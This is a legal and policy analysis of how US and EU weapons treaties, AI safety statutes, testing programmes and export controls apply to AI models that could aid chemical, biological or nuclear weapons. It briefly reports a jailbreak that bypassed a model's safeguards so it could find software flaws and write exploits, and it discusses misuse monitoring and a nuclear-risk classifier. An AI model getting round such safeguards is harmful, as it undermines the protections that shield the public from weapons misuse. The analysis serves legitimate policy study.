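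The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has the centre lead evaluations of advanced models for national security risks and work with agencies that have relevant expertise. It also adds explosives to the usual CBRN list. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that the 2024 memorandum had a similar provision, so testing for weapons risks survived the change of administration better than the draft guidelines did.

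The plan's firmest biosecurity measure would require institutions that receive federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers. An enforcement mechanism would replace voluntary attestation. The plan places no comparable duty on AI developers and lets them decide whether to release a model's weights. Neither its biosecurity section nor its section on model evaluations mentions a weapons treaty.

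The plan does mention treaty bodies when it discusses export controls on AI technology. It recommends agreements among smaller groups of countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". This passage is about chips and other parts of the AI industry, so it is not a rejection of the BWC or the CWC.

Testing under these policies is voluntary but fairly extensive. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. The centre can use outside contractors for chemical and biological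 tests. One contractor, Signature Science, announced an agreement to develop benchmarks, with task orders capped at $3 million (Signature Science, 2025).

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about hacking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. It does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

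The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise certain crimes committed with AI. It names the statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, but not those on biological or chemical weapons. It also covers "all other applicable Federal criminal laws", but only when somebody uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime during a break-in. Using a chatbot to plan a chemical attack, without hacking anything, would still be a crime, but not one the order prioritises.

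The voluntary framework that followed, finalised in August, might be broader. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggested that work under the order could build on the centre's existing tests, which cover biosecurity and chemical weapons. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not released the text, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers these weapons or how it defines them.

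*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would replace this voluntary system with government hazard levels for AI models, based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Independent examiners would check the safeguards. The nuclear and biosafety rules govern safety at dangerous facilities whether or not the operator intends harm, so they suit AI developers better than the weapons bans do, although regulators would first have to agree on how to measure a model's hazard.

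### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost them up to $1 million.

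SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The act does not define these weapons, and it cites neither the weapons treaties nor the federal statutes that implement them.

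New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially took a similar approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model could cause or enable such harm in several ways, including through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. That version also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to a legal duty of care. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's transparency rules. The act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it does not define CBRN weapons.

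Both states could have cross-referenced an existing definition in one line. California's penal code defines weapons of mass destruction, and New York's penal law defines biological and chemical weapons for its terrorism offences. The omission will rarely matter for a nerve agent or a weaponised pathogen, which any court would recognise as a weapon. It could matter if somebody released a common industrial chemical to poison people. The general purpose criterion makes that chemical a weapon, and a court would probably reach the same result under SB 53, but it would have to do so without a definition in the statute.

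The casualty threshold is a bigger departure from the treaties, which have no minimum number of victims. A model that helped someone poison one person could be involved in a chemical weapons offence without creating a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. But the law covers foreseeable risks, so a developer has duties before any user plans an attack. It also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, much as the NIST draft focuses on marginal risk. This exclusion leaves room for dispute about a model that combines scattered public facts into something more useful than any one source.

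Congress could also limit these laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The federal weapons crimes

Congress wrote the treaty definitions into federal criminal law. Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code implements the BWC and makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. A separate offence is knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes do not reasonably justify. It carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors do not need to prove that the person planned an attack.

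Section 229, from the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, follows its treaty even more closely. The accompanying definition of a chemical weapon keeps the convention's tests of purpose, type and quantity.

Section 229 makes it a crime to knowingly assist "any person", in any way, to break the chemical weapons ban, but section 175 expressly covers knowing assistance only to "a foreign state or any organization", wording that resembles the BWC's own narrow clause. Someone who helps a lone individual make a biological weapon can still be guilty under the general federal law on aiding and abetting. Section 2339A also bans material support for either offence, including expert advice, if the supporter knows or intends that the help will go towards the crime.

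Another provision, section 842(p), makes it illegal to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making one, with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving such information to a particular person while knowing that he or she plans to use it that way. A chatbot's instructions could count as such information, but if nobody at the company knows about the conversation, it is hard to see who would have the necessary knowledge or intent.

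The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers scan for misuse automatically and have people check what the software flags. An employee who reads a flagged conversation may gain the knowledge that makes further help a possible crime. Developers can't safely avoid this by refusing to look, because US courts can treat deliberate blindness to an obvious crime as knowledge. Still, a company with weaker monitoring will usually know less, so criminal law alone gives developers a poor incentive to look for misuse.

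Courts may also read the statutes more narrowly than the treaties. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used section 229 to charge a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a door knob to injure her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. The Supreme Court accepted that the definition, read literally, might cover her conduct, but it ruled that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. An AI developer that copied the statutory definition into its safety policy would therefore cover some conduct that federal prosecutors can't charge under section 229, which is probably an advantage for a safety policy.

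### Nuclear secrecy and the testing of models

Federal law also punishes people who make nuclear weapons or help foreign terrorists get them. For AI developers, however, the most distinctive nuclear rules concern information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it, and much of what the public knows about nuclear power is no longer in it.

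Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it falls into the category as soon as it exists, without a decision by any official. The definition does not specify who must have produced the data, and the government has long claimed that it covers private citizens' work. In 1979, the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which the writer had based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule is consistent with freedom of speech.

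The same reasoning could apply to a language model. If a model combined public facts into new and accurate weapons design data, its answer would seem to fit the definition of Restricted Data even if the training set contained no secrets. Disclosing such data is a crime if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way, so an accidental answer from a chatbot would be difficult to prosecute on this basis. It is also unclear whether the government could treat the model's weights as Restricted Data because they can produce such an answer.

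The rules on Restricted Data have a much clearer effect on testing. To judge a model's answer about nuclear weapons design, an evaluator has to know the correct answer, which may be secret. Access to Restricted Data generally requires a security clearance and a need to know. Even telling an uncleared developer which of its model's answers are right could disclose protected information. A company can hire virologists to test a model's knowledge of biology, but it needs the government to test the most sensitive nuclear questions.

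Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024, in a classified setting. The two organisations then developed a classifier, a program meant to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA provided a list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could access. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so the two organisations did not have to exchange weapons data or users' chats.

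In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and that it had begun using the classifier on Claude traffic. The figure is encouraging, but the tests used artificial conversations, which may be easier to sort than real ones. Independent researchers could repeat the test on conversations of their own, but they couldn't tell whether the list of indicators leaves out something important without access to the classified knowledge behind it.

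## How far does US export control law reach AI models and their answers?

Most technical information outside the nuclear field isn't secret, and the main US restriction on sharing it with foreigners is export control. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, including know-how that exists only as words or files. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

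US export control regulations can apply to a chatbot's answer, but usually only if the answer contains unpublished know-how for a controlled item or if the company knows it is helping a weapons programme. In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed a much wider power to require a licence before any foreigner could use a particular model, whatever the question. It used that power for 18 days, on a doubtful legal basis.

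### What the regulations cover

BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use, and on whether it is on the Commerce Control List. Most unlisted items can leave the country without a licence.

Other departments control some of the most sensitive information. The State Department controls technical data on munitions, including military toxic agents, and the Energy Department controls technology used to produce plutonium and enriched uranium. A foreign user's question about either subject would raise similar problems under different rules.

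AI models don't fit clearly into the EAR's categories of software and technology. BIS defines software as a collection of programs, and technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. The code that runs a model is software, but the trained weights are neither a program in the ordinary sense nor instructions for making anything. A note to the definition of technology lists "models" among the forms it can take, alongside blueprints and formulae. But the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI models.

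A model's answers are easier to classify than its weights because a written explanation of how to produce something is a standard example of "technology" under US export control law.

### A foreign user asks a question

Suppose a US company runs a model on servers in the United States. A user in a country outside the Australia Group asks how to produce an item on the Commerce Control List, and the model replies with a detailed procedure. The list controls both the item, because of its possible use in chemical or biological weapons, and the technology for producing it. The company knows only the user's email address and payment card.

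The company needs a licence only if the answer is technology in the legal sense. A general account of the relevant science is not, and BIS has no authority over information outside the definition. A working procedure would qualify. How the rule applies to an incorrect procedure is less clear. Invented steps are not "necessary" for producing anything, but the company can't tell them from real ones unless somebody with the right expertise reads the answer.

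The list generally controls only "required" technology, the part "peculiarly responsible" for giving an item its controlled characteristics. BIS explains this with an imaginary product that is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Three production technologies are enough to reach 399 MHz, and two more are needed to reach 400. Only those two are "required". By the same logic, an answer that covers only standard laboratory methods, useful for thousands of harmless products, needs no licence, while steps peculiar to the listed item may need one. A traditional exporter can ask a specialist to classify a manual before sending it abroad, but a model writes a new text for every user, often with standard methods and specific steps in the same paragraph, and no specialist checks it first.

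Even required technology is outside the regulations if it has been published. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example in an open library or on a public website. Similar exclusions cover patents, university courses and fundamental research intended for publication. If the model only repeated a procedure from an open journal, the company would not need a licence.

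This exclusion probably covers most chatbot answers, but the company may struggle to prove that it covers a particular one. Models learn from licensed and private material as well as public text, and there is rarely a reliable record of where a statement came from. A model can also combine published facts into a procedure that nobody has published. That procedure might not be exempt even though the facts would be, and section 734.7 has no test for deciding.

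BIS can also narrow the exclusion. It still controls certain computer files for making firearms after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. It has made no comparable exception for biological or chemical procedures.

If the answer contains required, unpublished technology, sending it to a user abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A company that checks only where its users are located would miss deemed exports.

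Whether a licence is needed then depends on the country. Some chemical and biological entries require one for nearly every destination, while others exempt Australia Group members. In this example the company probably needed a licence and did not have one. It could face a civil penalty even though it did not know what the user wanted or what the model had written. The company might argue that the user caused the export by asking the question. The outcome is hard to predict because the rules are based on a person deciding what to send.

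### When the company knows about a weapon

Part 744 of the regulations contains the US catch-all controls. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows someone will use it to design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS must refuse the licence if the export would materially contribute to the weapon. Section 744.2 sets a similar rule for nuclear explosives and certain other nuclear activities.

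In the example the company has no such knowledge, so neither section requires a licence. That could change if the user mentioned a weapon and the company's monitoring flagged the conversation. BIS defines knowledge to include "reason to know" as well as positive knowledge. An employee who read the exchange and did nothing could put the company in breach if the model then sent further technology. It is less certain whether an automated flag that no human has read gives the company reason to know.

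Sections 744.2 and 744.4 apply only to items subject to the EAR, so they do not stop anyone from sending published information to a weapons programme. Section 744.6 partly fills this gap by regulating people instead of items. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids US persons to "support" chemical or biological weapons work in any country without a licence. The nuclear ban exempts work in or by certain listed countries. US persons include American citizens, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States.

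Support includes performing any service "you know may assist or benefit" the weapons work. The section exempts published information from some of its rules on chip manufacturing, but this exemption explicitly does not limit the weapons ban. A US company that knew a customer was running a chemical weapons programme therefore could not avoid the ban by restricting its model to public sources. The ban is the export rule closest to the CWC's ban on assisting anyone "in any way".

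The word "may" can be read more or less broadly. A developer's own tests might show that its model can help a novice with part of a weapon's development. The broadest reading is that the developer then knows its service may assist such work and needs a licence to offer it to anyone. That reading would also make a general chemistry tutor unlawful without a licence, so the better view is that the company must know about a particular weapons project. The company in the example doesn't know of one, so section 744.6 requires no licence.

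US export law is weakest for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. Weights that anyone can download without restriction are published, so they are outside the EAR, including its weapons end-use rules in sections 744.2 and 744.4. Section 744.6 would still apply to a developer who knowingly helped a weapons programme use them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS classified the weights as technology, which is what the "E" in the code stands for. The main test was the amount of computing used in training, and a model's skill in chemistry or biology did not matter.

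The rule required a licence to export these weights to any country. It made an exception for companies headquartered in a short list of allied countries if they stored the weights in facilities that met security guidelines. It also covered weights produced abroad using controlled US chips, including fine-tuned versions. If a cloud provider helped a foreign customer train such a model and the customer then exported the weights without a required licence, BIS could treat the provider as having aided the violation.

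The rule did not cover published weights because nobody can practically contain a model's global distribution after its release, as Andrew Reddie, a policy researcher at Berkeley, explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The rule would not have affected the hosted model in the example either, since users who ask it questions never receive its weights.

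Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, where the provision on foreign-made weights still appeared in August 2026. It removed most of the rule, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

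### The letters to Anthropic

BIS can also use an is-informed letter to require a licence from one company without publishing a rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, shortly after the company released two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. Under the letter, access by any foreign person counted as a transfer that needed a licence, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States.

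Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the legal restriction didn't cover.

The government was worried about hacking. Researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could let people use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Amazon had passed on this concern, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

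The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* applies to the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest US export restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications under it with a presumption of denial.

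Neither ground concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Section 744.4 includes a separate is-informed power for chemical and biological weapons, but the government did not use it in the letter. The episode is therefore evidence of how far the government will stretch export law to restrict a model, but it does not show how the government would judge a model's help with a pathogen.

A second letter, on 26 June, partly reopened access to Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic had also committed to working with the government on standards for releasing the models.

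The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). S&P Global (2026) later called the outcome only a partial reversal.

### Is access to a model an export?

The underlying difficulty, as Reddie explains, is that the weights of a hosted model never leave the United States and only access to its capabilities crosses the border. Export law has traditionally controlled the movement of things or information, but a user of Fable 5 who asks for a poem receives neither the model nor any controlled know-how.

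BIS had long taken this view. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when the letter went out. They would not protect the company in the earlier example, because an answer that contains controlled technology transfers it. But they are strong evidence against a licence requirement for all access to a model, including conversations that contain nothing sensitive.

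A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, supports the same conclusion. Still pending at the end of June, it would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt about existing powers.

Mayer Brown also questions whether the models counted as technology. The department had never before controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. To count as technology, something has to be necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and the department did not name one in its letter. It could perhaps have named hacking software, but a model that can write such software isn't obviously "necessary" for it in the way a design document is.

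The letter's geographical reach is another weakness. Section 744.22 concerns the intelligence services of particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government's best reply is that accounts are easy to share and foreign agents can pose as ordinary customers, so a narrower rule would have left a risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing misuse by military intelligence. That supports some restriction, but it is a weak justification for excluding every foreign person.

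In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the process. They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. If so, the licence requirement would have done little to keep the capability from foreign intelligence services. The members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before it treated the models as an emerging technology.

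Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the action at a House hearing in July. S&P Global reports that he denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. The department's AI testing centre, CAISI, handles such assessments. Kessler confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required, because is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licence applications.

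His answer on process works better for section 744.22(b) than for section 4817. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS inform a company directly and doesn't mention other agencies. Section 4817 also allows interim controls by letter, but the members were asking about identifying a technology as emerging. That step comes earlier, and the procedure for reviewing licences has no bearing on it.

Kessler added, S&P Global reports, that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer skips the voluntary testing process in the June executive order. The process is therefore less voluntary than the order suggests, because a developer can legally decline to share a model before release but might then receive a letter that cuts off its customers' access overnight. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wants a statutory process that is transparent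 and based on technical facts.

In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a judge to cancel the letter's directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so an argument about the limits of the department's power is one of the few available. The government has since lifted the restrictions, which may have given the court a reason to dismiss the case without deciding whether access is an export.

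### The position in late 2026

The rule that removed entry 4E091 in November 2026 also addressed remote access to computing power. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capacity, equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

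BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting computers in third countries. It addresses what those customers could train or run on American hardware. The licence requirement applies to the physical chips, so the rule does not treat a language model's answer as an export and does not need to. Morrison Foerster calls some claims in the rule about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable.

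The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights, and the restrictions on Anthropic's models have ended. Developers still have to comply with older rules on controlled technology and weapons end uses, which BIS wrote without chatbots in mind. BIS has added some biological software and laboratory instruments to the list since 2021, but these are specific tools, not general models. BIS has not withdrawn its claim that it can restrict foreign access to a model by letter.

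Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS would identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish a temporary control in a category that the EAR reserves for new items. Developers could then check their models against that control before release. For biological and chemical risks, BIS could instead use its is-informed power under section 744.4, which applies worldwide and so avoids one objection to the Anthropic letter. But that power covers specific exports, or exports of specified items to a certain end user, so it is poorly suited to barring all foreigners from a model. BIS would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export.

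## How do EU AI misuse provisions use existing weapons law?

The EU deals with AI and weapons in two separate sets of rules. The AI Act and its code of practice prioritize CBRN risk, but their provisions on it cite no weapons treaty. The Dual-Use Regulation, which governs exports, cites the treaties and copies the supplier regimes' lists, but those lists don't include general-purpose AI models. Some protein-design models probably fall outside both sets of rules.

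### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its strictest rules for AI models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply regardless of what a provider knows about any user, so Article 55 comes close to the duty of care that the weapons treaties lack.

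The AI Act mentions weapons in Recital 110, not in Article 55. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to CBRN risks, including how AI models could lower the barriers to developing or using such weapons.

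Those approaches are AI policy documents, not weapons treaties. The recital's wording closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 agreed in 2023. The G7 text mentioned lower barriers for "non-state actors", the term used in Resolution 1540, but the EU dropped that phrase, which was the only wording that recalled weapons law. The recital still covers non-state actors because it isn't limited to any type of user.

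The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The treaties still apply if a government uses such a system in a weapons programme.

### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives companies one way to show they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still meet Article 55 by other means. The Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

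Every signatory must assess four risks, regardless of its own view of its model: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines the first as "Risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire or use "related weapons or materials", or significantly increasing their potential impact.

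The chapter does not define these weapons or cite the BWC, the CWC, the Australia Group or export control law. It acknowledges only in general terms that other EU laws complement it. Its definition of the risk is broader than the treaties in some respects, because it covers accidents and radiological weapons and does not require hostile intent. However, a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, so help with poisoning one person would probably not qualify, as under California's SB 53.

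As in the California and New York laws, the missing definition matters mainly for common industrial chemicals. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, could resolve this by citing the CWC's definition in guidance. That should not be controversial, since all 27 member states have accepted the definition.

For CBRN risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and the signatory must normally involve independent evaluators too. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The signatory chooses its own tiers, much as US developers would under the NIST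 draft, but in the EU it must justify its decision to a regulator.

The chapter makes some allowance for secret weapons information by suggesting "proxy evaluations for classified materials", meaning tests that stand in for secret ones, and by letting companies redact their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it. An American developer could therefore send a report that omits its most important nuclear results. France, the only EU member state with nuclear weapons, presumably has experts who could judge such results, but the chapter gives national weapons laboratories no role.

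The AI Office is paying for outside expertise. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes a three-year project led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its partners include specialists in threat modelling, CBRN threats and building model tests.

### The export control list

The recitals of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), cite Resolution 1540, the CWC and the BWC as sources of the duty to control exports. Article 3 requires an authorisation to export anything in Annex I, the control list drawn from the CWC and the supplier regimes. Annex I contains more than 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on export controls in 2024.

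The Commission updates Annex I, usually to match decisions in the regimes. In November 2025 it added, for the first time, items that the regimes had not formally agreed on, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), on the Commission's powers to amend the list, explains that member states had committed to controlling these extra items uniformly. The EU could perhaps add AI models in the same way, without waiting for a regime to reach consensus, but its member states would first have to make a similar commitment.

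Recent updates to the EU's dual-use export control list, Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, do not seem to have added AI models. The 2025 update added laboratory equipment called peptide synthesisers, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The next update took effect on 20 November 2026. Its summary in *Check your material master*, by the customs software company AEB, mentions chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits, special materials and aerospace technology, but no AI models.

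Article 9 also lets each member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland controls advanced processors of the kind used to train AI, while Spain and the Netherlands control items such as quantum computers and semiconductor equipment. Lester's summary mentions no AI models on any of the three lists.

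### A European company hosts a model

Under Article 2 of the Dual-Use Regulation, an export includes sending software or technology electronically outside the EU, or "making available in an electronic form" such items to people there. If a French company's language model gives a user in Brazil a procedure that counts as controlled technology, the company has probably exported it.

Like US law, EU law exempts public information and basic scientific research, and generally controls a procedure only if it is "required" technology for a listed item. The nuclear rule is broader because it covers technology "directly associated with" listed nuclear goods.

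The phrase "making available" might also cover use of the model itself. As in the United States, though, the better reading is probably that users receive only the model's answers. As long as no list includes AI models, the question matters mainly for the catch-all control.

The European Commission has given exporters little help with this. In 2024, national and Commission officials discussed electronic transfers, technical assistance and the meaning of "exporter", but the Commission published guidelines that year only on cyber-surveillance exports and on collecting licensing data. In October 2025, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) was still asking for guidance on what counts as an electronic export. SIPRI found that the way multilateral export control standards apply to AI models is "open to interpretation", and that many states are unsure how to apply them.

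Article 4 is the EU's catch-all control and works like the Australia Group's. A company needs an export licence if the national authority warns it of a possible weapons purpose, and it must notify the authority if it already knows of one. A general-purpose model should qualify as a dual-use item because it has both civil and military uses. The French government could therefore use Article 4 to stop a French company from sending a copy of its model to a suspicious laboratory abroad. It is less certain that the government could also block the laboratory's chatbot account under Article 4, because using a hosted model may not be an export.

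Member states may also require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a weapons use. Flanders and Wallonia do this, according to a European Commission notice (2026). A developer in Flanders may therefore need a licence on those grounds, while a competitor in another member state would have no duty until it knew more.

The EU has closed one gap in the Australia Group's system. Before a member state allows an export, it must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one and, if so, consult that state. This applies even to refusals under catch-all controls, which the Australia Group's no-undercut policy excludes.

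Article 8, which covers technical assistance, seems to fit a chatbot better. The regulation defines this assistance to include "instruction, advice, training" and the transfer of working knowledge by electronic means. It does not require the adviser to be human, though its examples suggest the drafters had human advisers in mind.

Even if a chatbot's answers qualify as technical assistance, Article 8 normally applies only when they relate to a listed item and the company either knows of a weapons purpose or has been warned of one by the authorities. Member states can extend the rule to unlisted items and to cases where the company only suspects such a purpose. Public information is exempt, as is assistance to ten partner countries, including the United States. An authorisation must identify the end user and that person's exact location, details that the provider of a mass-market chatbot usually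 does not know.

These export rules mostly do not apply when the user is in the EU. If someone in Lyon asks the French company's model for help with a weapon, nothing leaves the EU. The exception is technical assistance to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting the EU. For other users inside the EU, the company's main obligations come from the AI Act and national criminal law.

### A European company publishes its weights

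If the French company instead publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, the published weights would generally be free of list controls even if the EU had listed the model, because the notes to Annex I exempt most software "in the public domain". It is less clear whether the company would need a licence for the initial publication, when the weights are not yet public.

A dispute in the Netherlands raised the same question about a scientific paper. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing research on bird flu in an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving the legal question open.

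A government could make the same argument about a listed model. For an unlisted model, it would have to use the catch-all, which requires some reason to think that the weights may be intended for a weapon. That is hard to show when a company releases a model to everyone for ordinary commercial reasons.

The AI Act is better suited to this situation because it applies before release. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from Article 55. The Code calls for signatories to choose safeguards that suit their release strategy, such as keeping the weights private at first. A company that follows the Code cannot publish a model whose CBRN risk it judges unacceptable, even if it has no reason to suspect any particular user.

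### Models that work on biological sequences

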